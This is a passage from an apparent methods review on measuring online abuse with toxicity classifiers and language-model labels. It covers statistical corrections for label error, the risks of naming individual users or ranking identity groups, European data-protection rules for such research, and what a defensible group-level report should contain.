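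Egami and colleagues tested the method with Flan-UL2, an open language model from Google, by estimating how common various labels were in 17 datasets. The model correctly labeled 57% of the 500 texts in a toxicity dataset, and its uncorrected estimate was off by 34.8 points. With 100 hand labels, the correction reduced the average bias to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time. But the hand labels alone did almost as well, with a typical error of 5.0 points, compared with 4.9 for the corrected estimate. For misinformation, where the model labeled 78% of texts correctly, the correction cut the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3. In both cases the hand labels removed the bias, and the model only made the estimate a little more precise.

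### Correcting a regression

Many studies use a classifier's labels in a regression, for example to test whether toxicity depends on who wrote a comment or how many likes it received. TeBlunthuis and colleagues simulated four cases, in which the classifier measured either a predictor or the outcome, and its errors were either random or related to another variable in the regression. The simulated classifier was right only 72–74% of the time, and the researcher had 100 to 400 hand labels.

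They compared four corrections:

- Maximum likelihood adjustment, their own method, models how the classifier's label depends on the true label and the other variables. It then weighs the possible true labels of each unlabelled text.
- Multiple imputation fills in the missing human labels many times and pools the results.
- GMM calibration predicts the missing human labels from the classifier's labels and combines the result with an estimate from the hand-labelled texts.
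- Pseudo-likelihood uses only summary error rates, such as the true and false positive rates.

The table shows which methods recovered the true relationship as the amount of data grew.

| Method | Predictor, random errors | Predictor, systematic errors | Outcome, random errors | Outcome, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple imputation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
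| GMM calibration | Yes | No | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |
| Pseudo-likelihood | No | No | No | No |

The paper's summary says that multiple imputation handles random errors in the outcome, but its simulation found that it did not. When a predictor had systematic errors, leaving them uncorrected gave an effect in the wrong direction.

A study of whether one group writes more abuse than another belongs in the last column, because toxicity is the outcome and the errors differ by group. Only maximum likelihood adjustment worked there, and unless the dataset was large, it wasn't much better than using the hand labels alone. It also requires a correct model of the errors. If the false positive rate depends on whether a comment mentions an identity and the model leaves that out, the correction can fail. Design-based supervised learning doesn't need a correct model of the errors,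 but the simulations didn't include it.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend analysing the hand-labelled texts first and using a classifier only if the answer isn't precise enough. That advice would suit many studies, since 90% of the 48 they reviewed reported simple statistics such as proportions, which a hand-labelled sample can often estimate well enough.

### Labels from language models

Language models are often more accurate than older classifiers, but they give researchers more choices, and each choice can change the result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science studies. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time. In 94% of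 the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong whenever the two sets of labels gave results on different sides of the usual significance threshold. Results close to the threshold were wrong most often. Newer models may also do better. But accuracy alone wouldn't solve the problem, since 16% of conclusions were still wrong in one task with an F1 of 0.96.

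Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections. Without one, 30–38% of hypotheses with no real effect gave a significant result, instead of the expected 5%. With 100 human labels and no language model, the rate was about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, also greatly reduced false findings. But they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points, compared with mixing human and model labels without a correction. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

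*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) is more favourable to corrections. On four datasets, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference both gave estimates closer, on average, to those from full expert labelling than a small expert sample did. Design-based supervised learning was better overall but less consistent. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. A correction can bring an estimate closer to the truth and still leave a margin of error too wide for a significant result. A corrected comparison that finds no significant difference between two groups is therefore weak evidence that they are equally abusive.

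Averaging the labels from repeated runs is cheaper than labelling by hand, but it reduces only the errors that vary between runs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends also having experts label 5–10% of the texts, because averaging can't remove errors the runs share. That percentage makes little sense for a large corpus, since even 5% of a million posts is 50,000 labels. The margin of error depends mainly on the number of labels, so 1,000 would be as useful for a million posts as for a hundred thousand.

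### Correction without trusted labels

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a correction that needs no trusted human labels. It compares three or more imperfect sets of labels, for example from different language models. Three models that each assign a yes-or-no label can produce eight combinations of labels. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and each model's true and false positive rates. If the models make their mistakes independently and do better than guessing, the frequencies are enough to work out all seven unknowns.

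Toxicity classifiers are unlikely to make independent errors. Perspective and Detoxify, for example, were both trained on Jigsaw's data and probably share many mistakes. If three models all flag a harmless joke, the method can't detect the error. Egami and Shin therefore require independence only among texts with similar measured features. If every model overestimates the toxicity of texts containing the word "gay", the method can allow for this by estimating separate error rates for those texts, but it can't correct a shared error that the features don't capture, such as a failure to recognise friendly insults. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families, and with more than three models a researcher can partly test the independence assumption.

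The corrections that use human labels have a similar weakness because they treat the labels as the truth. Suppose annotators recognise all the abuse in a community but also mistake 3% of its harmless posts for abuse, perhaps because they don't know the dialect. If the true prevalence is 5%, the corrected estimate will settle at about 7.9%, and labelling more posts won't remove the error. Egami and Shin's method can also allow for annotators' mistakes, but annotators who all misread the same dialect don't make independent mistakes.

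## Why do studies avoid calling individual users hateful?

A classifier's flag is weak evidence against the person who wrote the post. When abuse is rare, most flags can be wrong, and even a correct flag may not establish what the writer meant. Publishing the result can also expose the writer to strangers who treat it as proven. Some recent papers withhold results about individual users to protect their privacy, but classifier error alone would justify withholding them.

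### From a flagged post to a flagged user

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are abusive and a classifier flags 90 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless posts, it adds 495 false flags, and only about 15% of the 585 flagged posts are abusive. If it flags 15% of the harmless posts, it adds 1,485 false flags, and the abusive share of flagged posts falls below 6%.

Both false positive rates are realistic. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured toxicity in 25 Reddit communities that discuss AI, most of them devoted to arguing for or against it. They first tested several detectors on 766 posts that three team members had labelled. Their figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini, the model they chose, wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless posts, and GPT-5-mini about 17%.

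GPT-5.4-mini's flags were right 73% of the time in a sample where about 15% of posts were toxic. If the model kept the same error rates in a collection where only 1% of posts were toxic, about 14% of its flags would be right. Readers therefore can't use a published precision figure to judge how far to trust a flag from a forum where toxic posts are rarer.

The errors also add up over a user's posts. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1% will wrongly flag, on average, one of every 100 harmless posts. If the errors are independent, someone who writes 100 harmless posts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of at least one false flag. A study that counted anyone with a flagged post as hateful would wrongly label most harmless users who write that many posts.

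Requiring several flags before calling a user hateful works well if the classifier's errors are independent. They usually aren't, because people tend to keep the same dialect, friends and favourite subjects from one post to the next. The table compares two invented populations of harmless users who have each written 100 posts and who receive an average of one false flag each. In the first, every user has a false positive rate of 1%, while in the second, a tenth of users have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero.

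| Rule for labelling a user hateful | Harmless users labelled, errors spread evenly | Harmless users labelled, errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 flagged post | 63% | 10% |
| At least 3 flagged posts | 8% | 10% |
| At least 5 flagged posts | 0.3% | 9.8% |

Concentrated errors leave most harmless users unaffected, but they make repeated flags much weaker evidence of abuse. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 users regularly post abuse and that all 100 get at least five flags. If errors were spread evenly, 34 harmless users would also get five flags, so 75% of the users identified by the five-flag rule would be abusive. If errors were concentrated, about 970 harmless users would get five flags, and only 9% of those identified would be abusive. Many of those 970 might be people like the drag queens whose friendly insults Perspective wrongly rated as toxic.

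Zhang and colleagues' counts show that a label for users depends strongly on how much they post. GPT-5.4-mini flagged at least one post by 7.6% of users who had posted once, 41% of those with 6 to 20 posts, and 73% of those with more than 100. Some of that rise would happen even if nobody posted abuse. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts, with independent errors, 40% of users with ten harmless posts would get at least one flag. The model was right more often than not in the test sample, so the study's flags were not necessarily mostly false, but whether a user "has posted something toxic" is still close to a measure of how much they post.

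Ignoring how much and where people post can even reverse a finding. Zhang and colleagues compared all authors with those who had posted about practical measures against AI, such as software that disguises images from models in training. Of the latter, 27% had also posted something toxic, compared with 11% of all authors. Their odds of having a toxic post were three times as high before any adjustment and 1.4 times as high after adjusting for the number of posts. After also adjusting for each author's main community, the odds were 0.69 times as high, which means these authors were less likely to have a toxic post than similarly active authors in the same community.

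Averaging the scores of a user's posts would remove most of the effect of activity, but not the effect of dialect or subject. If a user's harmless posts all score too high, the average will be too high as well.

### What a post can establish about its author

Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) argue in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* that most platform policies and legal definitions make abuse depend on someone's state of mind, usually the speaker's, but a classifier has only the words. In their example, ToxicBERT flagged a threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes as though it were literal.

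They concluded in July 2025 that even the best systems could not reliably infer intent from short texts, and that human readers find it hard too. Newer language models may well recognise the joke about the dishes but be unable to tell whether a friend or a stranger wrote an identical greeting with the f-word.

A post can arguably be hateful whatever its author meant. Wang and colleagues accept that some definitions of abuse are based on observable harm, not intent. A researcher who uses such a definition can label a post without guessing at anyone's motives. Calling the user hateful, however, attributes a lasting attitude to them, and one post is weak evidence of that. The user may have been repeating someone else's words or making a bad joke, or another person may have been using the account.

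Doubts about intent are hard to sustain when a user has attacked the same minority in fifty posts and people who know the setting have read them. The argument from intent applies mainly to users with few or ambiguous posts, who make up most of the users in a large collection. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 73% of users had posted only once.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving annotators and models more context, though they acknowledge that annotators may then disagree more, because people interpret the same background differently. They also suggest that platforms ask users about their purpose before they post. That could help moderators, but abusive users can lie, and it can't help researchers working with an archive of old posts.

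### Tracing a post back to a person

Removing the username from a quoted post often does little to hide its author, because anyone can search for the exact words. The usual defence is to paraphrase the post, change incidental details such as a place or a date, and search for the new version to check that it doesn't lead back to the original.

When a study paraphrases a post, readers can no longer judge the label for themselves. This matters most in studies of classifier error, where the exact wording is often the evidence. For example, paraphrasing a post in African American English into standard English would remove the feature that caused the false flag.

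Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text*, list two alternatives to quoting posts word for word: synthetic examples that closely resemble the originals, and detailed descriptions. Synthetic examples give the best protection because there is no real post for a reader to find. They can illustrate a type of post, but they can't prove that anyone wrote one.

Derczynski and colleagues mainly worry about the people targeted by harmful text and the researchers and readers who have to see it. They warn that copying a post into a dataset leaves its harm "frozen in time" and spreads it wherever the dataset goes. Copying can also harm the person who wrote the post, because someone who regrets a post can delete it from the site but not from every copy of a dataset.

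Withholding usernames can also protect people less than it seems to. Jiang and Vosoughi paid crowd workers to guess the age, race and gender of Twitter users, and withheld exact usernames partly to protect those users' privacy. In one version of the task, however, the workers still saw the display name, self-description, profile picture and cover photo, so anyone who knew the person would probably have recognised the profile.

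Totals can also reveal individuals if the groups are small or overlap. For example, if a study reports 41 flagged posts by a forum's 20 moderators, and elsewhere reports 12 by the 19 moderators other than the founder, readers can work out that the founder wrote the other 29.

Zhang and colleagues' table of authors has a milder version of this problem. Only 70 authors had more than 100 posts, and the paper names the communities and the public archives it used. A determined reader could probably list those 70 accounts and would then know that 51 of them had at least one post labelled toxic, though not which 51. Merging the smallest categories would have prevented this with little loss of detail.

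### What a label can lead to

A published label reaches people who never see the evidence behind it. A hostile crowd or an employer could act on it, and the person concerned may not even know that the study exists. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, collected press reports of related harms:

- The game developer Zoe Quinn, a target of the Gamergate campaign, had to leave home after someone posted Quinn's address on Twitter.
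- Activists and journalists in the Middle East complained that Facebook's software had mistaken their posts for promotion of terrorism and removed their accounts. Facebook acknowledged that a moderator who knew the region and the language had to review such decisions.
- Small businesses lost revenue when Facebook removed innocuous advertisements. The owners did not know why, so they couldn't avoid the same thing happening again.

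Jiang and Vosoughi add that automated systems often don't allow manual appeals. They report that some people of colour keep back-up accounts and warn each other when one of them disappears, because platforms have suspended users for describing discrimination.

These harms make it plausible that a researcher's label could do damage, but none of them came from one, so they don't show how often that happens. A mistaken label is also harder to undo in a research paper than on a platform. A platform can restore an account, but a correction in a journal won't reach everyone who downloaded the data or read about the study in the news. Claims about whole identity groups can also do harm, even when nobody can trace the individual posts.

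### What data protection law requires

European law favours aggregate results, but it doesn't require every study of online hate to publish only totals. The strongest wording is in recital 162 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. As reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, it describes the result of processing for statistical purposes as "not personal data, but aggregate data", and says that neither this result nor the personal data behind it is used to support decisions about a particular person. The UK Statistics Authority's *Guidance on the Safeguards of Statistical Processing* (2018) repeats that definition.

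A recital helps courts interpret the law but isn't itself binding, and this one defines only statistical purposes. Scientific research is a separate category, and researchers may have a legitimate reason to discuss an identifiable person.

Article 89(1) is binding and covers both categories. It requires safeguards that keep the use of personal data to a minimum (DPO Centre, *Article 89*). These can include pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. If researchers can achieve their purpose with data that doesn't identify anyone, they must use that data. Researchers studying whether abuse on a site rose in March can compare two totals, so they would struggle to justify publishing a table of named users.

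The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out a more detailed reading in April 2026. EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) are still a consultation draft. They allow researchers to process directly identifying data only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate, and they include protective measures for publishing results among the possible safeguards. Three other points matter for studies of hate:

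- **Inferences count.** The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data such as sexual orientation, religion and political opinions, and this covers sensitive information that someone infers from other data. A model's guess that a user is gay therefore needs the same care as the user's own statement. A label such as "white nationalist" would probably count too, since it attributes a political opinion.
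- **A public post isn't always free to use.** Researchers may rely on an exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly" made public, but they should check that the platform's settings required an active choice to publish. The exception doesn't cover what a friend posted about someone. Nor does one disclosure open up everything else in the same category.
- **Offences have their own rule.** Private organisations need explicit authorisation to process data about criminal offences. That could affect a study that labels named users' posts as illegal hate speech.

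The EDPB gives an example of good practice in which psychologists study public profiles on a social network. They check the privacy settings, replace names with codes before adding anything to the dataset, tell the users through the platform and let them object. Contacting every user would be difficult in a study of a million accounts, and the GDPR makes exceptions to the duty to inform people when doing so would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research.

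Besides the rules on data protection, a platform's terms may restrict what researchers can collect, keep or quote, and a university's ethics board may set further conditions. Researchers have to check the terms in force when they collect the posts, because a platform can change them.

The United Kingdom has gone further than the EU in restricting decisions about individuals. A 2025 Act added a chapter on research and statistics to the UK's version of the GDPR, which is still called *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Act initially brought the chapter into force only for specified purposes. Under the new Article 84C, a project's safeguards are inadequate if the processing is likely to cause substantial damage or distress to a person in the data. They are also inadequate if the processing is meant to support decisions about a particular person,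 except in approved medical research. This second condition makes part of recital 162 binding and extends it from statistics to research.

The EU is also revising its law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes the dispute over this definition in the European Parliament. The Commission's definition accepts research that also serves a commercial interest. Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading the work, wants to limit it to autonomous research in the public interest. A moderation company that studied its customers' users might qualify under the Commission's definition but not under Kaljurand's.

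The Commission also proposed that data should not always count as personal just because it could identify somebody. That might have made it easier to share tables of toxicity scores with codes in place of usernames. The member states rejected the change in October 2026 and want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The definition of research was also still open in late November, when Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* called for further amendments before the final negotiations.

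### The reasons researchers give

Zhang and colleagues used author identifiers only for aggregate statistics, paraphrased every Reddit post they gave as an example, and left out usernames, links and the names of the communities where the examples came from. They did this for privacy, explaining that people who post in public still have expectations about how others will use their words. Their ethics board approved the study. They don't mention the risk of labelling somebody wrongly in their ethics statement, although they report the model's error rates and check whether correcting for them changes their main result.

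The paper's practice is slightly less strict than its ethics statement. It reports that one developer wrote 54% of the posts in a named community, which is a statistic about one person whom any reader could find. Reporting it is harmless here because the developer was openly promoting a tool and the figure measures activity, not toxicity. The paper also prints some paraphrased insults in quotation marks, so a reader who skips the ethics statement could mistake them for the users' own words.

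Tedeschini and Fasulo's concerns about privacy and Chance and colleagues' objection to surveillance, both from 2026, are similar. Three papers can't show what most researchers do, but the emphasis on privacy matters in practice because protecting privacy and avoiding wrong labels require different precautions. Paraphrasing a post keeps its author from being found with a search engine, and checking its label by hand corrects errors, but neither precaution does both.

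An ethics statement that mentioned error would need to report, for example, the false positive rate for users and whether repeated flags tend to fall on the same harmless people. Researchers could estimate both by hand-labelling all the posts of a random sample of users. Most validation uses a random sample of posts, which gives little information about how errors cluster because it rarely includes many posts by the same person.

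### Does aggregate reporting shield serious abusers?

A critic could say that if a few accounts are responsible for much of the abuse on a site, a study that publishes only totals protects them by leaving them unnamed and free to continue.

Studies avoid calling individual users hateful partly because they can report how concentrated abuse is without naming anyone. If a study reports that ten accounts wrote a third of the abusive posts, for example, a platform can see that acting against a few users would make a large difference. Before reporting this, the researchers would need to read those accounts' posts, because when a classifier's errors are concentrated, the accounts it flags most often may include the ones it misreads most.

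Studies also avoid calling individual users hateful because identifying abusers is a job for moderators and courts, which have procedures that a research paper lacks. A moderator can read the whole conversation, apply a published rule, tell the user which post broke it and hear an appeal. A court can also examine who controlled the account, and the accused can answer the evidence. These procedures often work badly, as the complaints about Facebook show, but the accused can at least challenge a wrong decision.

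Classifiers are still useful in that process. In the example with 585 flagged posts, a moderator who spent a minute on each could read them all in about ten hours and would find 90 of the 100 abusive posts. The flags would be wrong 85% of the time if treated as verdicts, but they save the moderator from reading the other 9,415 posts.

Aggregate reporting doesn't prevent researchers from privately reporting a credible threat to the platform or the police after reading the post in context. They should decide in advance who will do this and when. However, processing data to routinely supply a platform with lists of users to ban would no longer be statistical in the sense of recital 162, and in the UK it would fail the test in Article 84C.

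Public figures are the main exception. The EDPB's guidelines allow political scientists to process opinions that politicians have published on social media, and voters have an interest in how their representatives speak. But being a public figure weakens only the privacy argument. A classifier can still falsely flag a senator who quotes a slur to condemn it, so a study that names politicians should have people read the posts behind its claims.

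## Should studies report results for identity groups?

Studies should report how often their classifier misjudges texts by or about each group. They can also report how much abuse each group receives, once they have corrected for those mistakes. They should rarely report that one group writes more abuse than another, because few studies have the evidence for that claim and it reflects badly on millions of people who never posted anything.

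### Half of all misogynistic tweets

In spring 2016, the British think tank Demos collected 1.5 million tweets that contained either of two sexual insults for women, according to the World Economic Forum's *This research reveals the full extent of online misogyny* (2016). Software labelled more than 200,000 of them aggressive. Another program then guessed each sender's gender from the username and profile description, and Demos reported that women had sent about half of the aggressive tweets.

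*More on The Demos Misogyny Study And The Gender Of The Sender*, by the blogger Echidne (2016), notes that Demos put the program's accuracy at about 85% but cited no source for the test behind that figure. Even if the figure is right, it does not settle the question. The table compares three hypothetical programs, each of which would classify about 85% of people correctly in a population with equal numbers of men and women.

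| Women identified correctly | Men identified correctly | True share of tweets from women if the program reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 50% |
| 95% | 75% | 36% |
| 75% | 95% | 64% |

Demos had an analyst check 250 of the tweets and concluded that the program slightly overestimated the share sent by men. But Echidne points out that Demos didn't explain how the analyst determined each sender's gender. An analyst who also relied on names and profiles would tend to repeat the program's mistakes. Even if the analyst made no mistakes, a sample of 250 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

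The published results disagree. The World Economic Forum puts women's share at 55%, while most news reports put it at 50%. Echidne's post says that the program labelled 48% of the senders male and 42% female, but also that women made up 52% once institutions were left out. One of those two results must have the male and female labels swapped.

Even a correct share of tweets wouldn't tell most readers what they wanted to know about the people sending them. Fortune (2016) wrote that "half of the offenders were women", but Demos had counted tweets, and a few accounts can send a lot of them. Whether women are as likely as men to send such a tweet also depends on how many women use Twitter and how much they post. If the software misclassified friendly or reclaimed uses of the two words as aggressive, and women wrote more of those, women's share came out too high. Splinter's *A new study claims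 that women are responsible for 50% of Twitter’s misogyny* doubted that two words could capture the full range of misogyny. Men may prefer other words, which this count would miss.

Despite these problems, the BBC gave the finding prominence. *Misogyny rife on social media, says think tank* first opened with the scale of the abuse, but about an hour later the BBC changed the opening to say that women posted half of it. A later version, *Twitter abuse*, put the 50% figure in its headline. The finding could still be true. Echidne thinks women may tweet misogyny about as often as men, since both grow up in the same culture, but wants much better studies before anyone says so.

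### Guessing who wrote a text

Researchers who compare groups of authors often guess each author's identity from names, dialect or profiles. Random errors in these guesses make a real gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 2% of one group's posts and 6% of the other's are abusive. If a program assigns 15% of each group's posts to the other group, the measured rates will be 2.6% and 5.4%.

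Errors that aren't random can create a gap in toxicity scores between groups, especially when a program guesses authors' identities from the same text that the classifier scores. If the word "queer" leads one program to label an author LGBTQ and another to raise the toxicity score, authors labeled LGBTQ will look more toxic however they behave.

Inferring someone's identity can also be harmful in itself. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) describes how researchers showed in 2009 that they could infer a Facebook user's sexual orientation from the user's friends. The paper classes this as a predictive privacy harm, in which statistics reveal something the person chose not to disclose. Yee and colleagues add that guessing people's identities can stereotype them and offend their dignity, and that using categories such as race uncritically can make these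 social creations seem natural.

Asking people avoids these problems, but the people who answer may not write like the people who don't.

### What an average says about a member

Even if every label is correct, a result for a group may not describe its members. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from figures about the groups or places they belong to. In this invented example, three forums have 100 members each, and every member has written ten posts.

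| Forum | Deaf members | All abusive posts | Abusive posts by deaf members | Abusive posts by hearing members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 19 of 900 (2%) |
| B | 30 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 3 of 300 (1%) | 47 of 700 (7%) |
| C | 60 | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 6 of 600 (1%) | 84 of 400 (21%) |

Deaf members write less abuse than hearing members in every forum. Abuse still rises with the number of deaf members, because hearing people who want to mock deaf people go to the forums where deaf people are. A researcher who had only the first three columns would see this rise and might wrongly conclude that deaf people are more abusive.

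*The impact of toxic trolling comments on anti-vaccine YouTube videos* reports that toxicity and fear were linked across videos but unrelated within individual comments. Someone who saw only the video-level figures might wrongly conclude that the toxic comments were the fearful ones.

An average can also describe almost nobody in the group. In 2017 Wired magazine ranked American states and towns by the share of comments that Perspective rated toxic, using data from the comment service Disqus. Park Forest, Illinois, ranked as the most toxic city, with 34% of its comments hostile, but VTDigger, a Vermont news site, reports that two authors wrote 99% of the hostile comments. If these two wrote only hostile comments, about 0.5% of everyone else's were hostile, far below the 4.7% that the Concord Monitor (2017) gives for New Hampshire, the least toxic state.

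Wired did warn that a few people have more influence on the figure for a small group, but this didn't prevent other mistakes. Deseret News' *Where do all the internet trolls live?* said that 12% of all toxic comments came from Vermont, which has about 0.2% of the US population. In the ranking, about 12% of Vermont's comments were toxic. The error probably did Vermonters little harm, but the same error in a table of religions or ethnic groups would be much more dangerous.

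Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, found that showing only averages makes readers more inclined to explain a gap between groups by the character of the people in them. In their first experiment, 329 American crowd workers looked at a chart of restaurant workers' pay in four groups. Some saw bars for the averages, and others saw a dot for every worker with the average marked. People who saw the bars agreed about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, with personal explanations, such as that one group works harder. The two sets of participants did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with external explanations, such as that one group works in more expensive restaurants.

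The effect is small, and the experiment was about pay. It could well be larger for abuse, because people choose what they post, so readers can more easily attribute a difference to the people themselves. A researcher who publishes a comparison of authors should therefore show how much members of each group vary, for example by giving the share of users who wrote no abuse. Plotting a dot for every user would show this variation even better, but in a small group it could reveal who the users are.

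### People who never posted

A claim about an identity group covers people who aren't in the data. If a study reports that a group is abusive, an employer or neighbour who reads this may treat a member of that group with suspicion, even if that person has never used the platform and has no posts to withdraw from the study.

Group privacy is the idea that a group has an interest in what others infer and publish about it, beyond the privacy of each member. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, argue that analysis that singles nobody out can still lead to decisions that put whole groups at risk. *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that people can lose control over how society sees them even while they remain anonymous. Replacing usernames with codes doesn't prevent either problem.

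Whether this interest amounts to a right is disputed. Loi and Christen (2019) accept that some groups have a right to a form of group privacy, but doubt that individuals or groups have a right to protection from inferences drawn from data. The experts consulted for *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) mostly treated the question as separate from ordinary data privacy. Eleven of the 13 agreed that penalising accurate predictions about people outside a dataset "requires a broader ethical framework". The paper also cites a legal analysis according to which such inferences could count as privacy violations, but treating them this way would probably raise free speech challenges in the United States.

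The dispute over whether there is a right to group privacy matters mainly when a finding is true. A study that wrongly describes an ethnic group as abusive harms its members either way. If the finding is right, the researcher has to weigh the stigma against whatever good the information could do. Studies based on toxicity scores seldom establish that a finding is right, because they seldom rule out the possibility that the classifier created the difference in scores between groups.

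### What pooled figures hide

Publishing only totals has victims too. Suppose that a site receives 100,000 harmless comments, 2,000 of them from deaf users, and that its developer retrains the classifier:

| | Harmless comments | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing users | 98,000 | 1,960 (2%) | 1,470 (1.5%) |
| Deaf users | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 800 (40%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,560 (2.6%) | 2,270 (2.3%) |

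The classifier's overall false positive rate fell from 2.6% to 2.3%, but the new version is worse for deaf users, and the original already flagged almost a third of their comments. Hearing users wrote 98% of all comments, so they almost entirely determine the overall rate.

Overall results can also hide poor performance in a particular language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. If most of the texts in an evaluation are English, the failure in Hindi will barely change the overall result. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want developers to validate and report performance separately for every language.

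Site-wide totals can also hide a rise in abuse against a small group. If the group receives 2% of the replies on a site, and the abusive share of those replies doubles from 5% to 10% while the share for everyone else stays at 2%, the site-wide rate rises only from 2.06% to 2.16%. That rate may even fall later, because people who are attacked often leave. Horizon's *The impact of online misogyny and sexism on participation and wellbeing* (2026) reports that women who experience or witness misogyny online censor themselves, quit platforms or take less part in public life.

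Even a privacy check can miss harm to a group if it measures only the whole dataset. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) examined how much releasing a dataset helps an adversary guess people's traits. For people with a cognitive disability, the adversary's predictions depended heavily on whether the release included their data, with a difference of 1.561 on a scale from 0 to 2. According to the paper, averaging over everyone can make such a harm too small to notice.

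Civil rights monitoring can't work without breakdowns by group, since unequal treatment is a difference between groups. Holder and Xiong worry about bar charts, but they also retell the story of Christine Darden, who worked on aerodynamics at NASA. NASA's leaders were "shocked at the disparity" when a bar chart compared the promotion rates of white men and women of colour, and the chart helped Darden and others move into more important roles.

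The chart was credible because an employer knows whom it has promoted, whereas a toxicity classifier only estimates who has been abusive. A civil rights body could still ask a platform how often it wrongly removes comments by deaf users, since people can check a sample of those removals by hand.

### Error rates, abuse received and abuse written

The case for restraint and the case for breakdowns are mostly about different results:

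| Result | Evidence that would justify publishing it | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group | A random sample of texts from each group, labelled by people who know how the group writes | Developers fix the wrong problem, and the classifier goes on misjudging the group's speech |
| Abuse received by group | Evidence of whom each text attacks, error rates for each targeted group, and the number of messages each group receives | A group under attack loses protection, or help goes to the wrong people |
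| Abuse written by group | Authors' own statements of their identity, error rates for each group's writing, similar topics and levels of activity, and results that don't depend on a few authors | Readers blame people who wrote no abuse, and a correction reaches few of them |

Error rates by group are the safest group results to publish because they describe the classifier rather than the groups. They also test whether the classifier applies the same standard to every group, a property called measurement invariance that any comparison between groups needs. Yee and colleagues did part of this test without knowing anything about who wrote the tweets, by comparing the errors of Twitter's abuse classifier on tweets that contained particular words.

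A word-based audit can't show whether the classifier treats Black users unfairly when their tweets contain none of the chosen words. To find that out, somebody has to know which users are Black, and here the two cases do conflict. Yee and colleagues accept that demographic data is sometimes necessary. Hartmann and colleagues want future classifiers to take account of who is speaking and who is targeted, but acknowledge that this means holding more personal data about the people "least able to absorb the risk".

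A panel of volunteers is a reasonable compromise. The volunteers state their identity and let researchers score their posts. The researchers publish only the classifier's error rates, not the share of each group's posts that it flagged, which readers could easily mistake for a ranking of the groups.

Abuse received is harder to measure, but the evidence doesn't have to come from a classifier. The Guardian commissioned a study of 70 million comments on its site, which compared how many its moderators had blocked under articles by men and by women. According to the World Economic Forum, eight of the ten most abused writers were women and the ten least abused were all men. Articles by women had more blocked comments in almost every section, so the difference doesn't come only from men and women writing for different sections. However, moderators also block comments that are disruptive but not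 abusive, and a blocked comment may attack someone other than the article's writer.

Researchers can use surveys to ask people who they are and what happened to them. New Zealand's Classification Office cites a survey in which 42% of LGBTIQ+ girls who had faced harassment said their sexual orientation or gender identity was the reason. This figure relies on the girls' own reading of their harassers' motives, and it doesn't show how many LGBTIQ+ girls were harassed. But the survey avoids the kind of bias Wang and Song found in two classifiers, which missed more hate against women.

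How much abuse a group writes is worth reporting only if the result would change what people do. Demos could argue that its result would, because a campaign aimed only at men would miss half the problem if women really sent half the tweets. But it is often more useful to ask how the abuser knows the victim. The Classification Office also cites a UK study by the charity Refuge, in which 36% of women had experienced online abuse and 16% of those women had experienced it from a partner or ex-partner. That finding points to practical help, such as securing accounts that a former partner can still get into, without ranking identity groups.

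### What a defensible report contains

A study that reports results by group should give readers enough to judge whether the classifier created the difference:

- the exact version of the model, the dates when the researchers used it and, for a language model, the full prompt and settings
- the threshold, and whether the main result survives at other thresholds
- true and false positive rates for each group, with 95% intervals
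- the size of the hand-labelled sample from each group, how the researchers drew it and who labelled it
- the smallest number of texts and authors behind any published figure
- wording that describes the flagged texts and makes no claim about the people

Wang and Song's study mostly satisfies the first item. They published their prompts and the two dates in September 2026 when they ran the models. But they accessed one of the four models as "deepseek-flash", a name with no version number, so anyone who repeats the test may get a different model.

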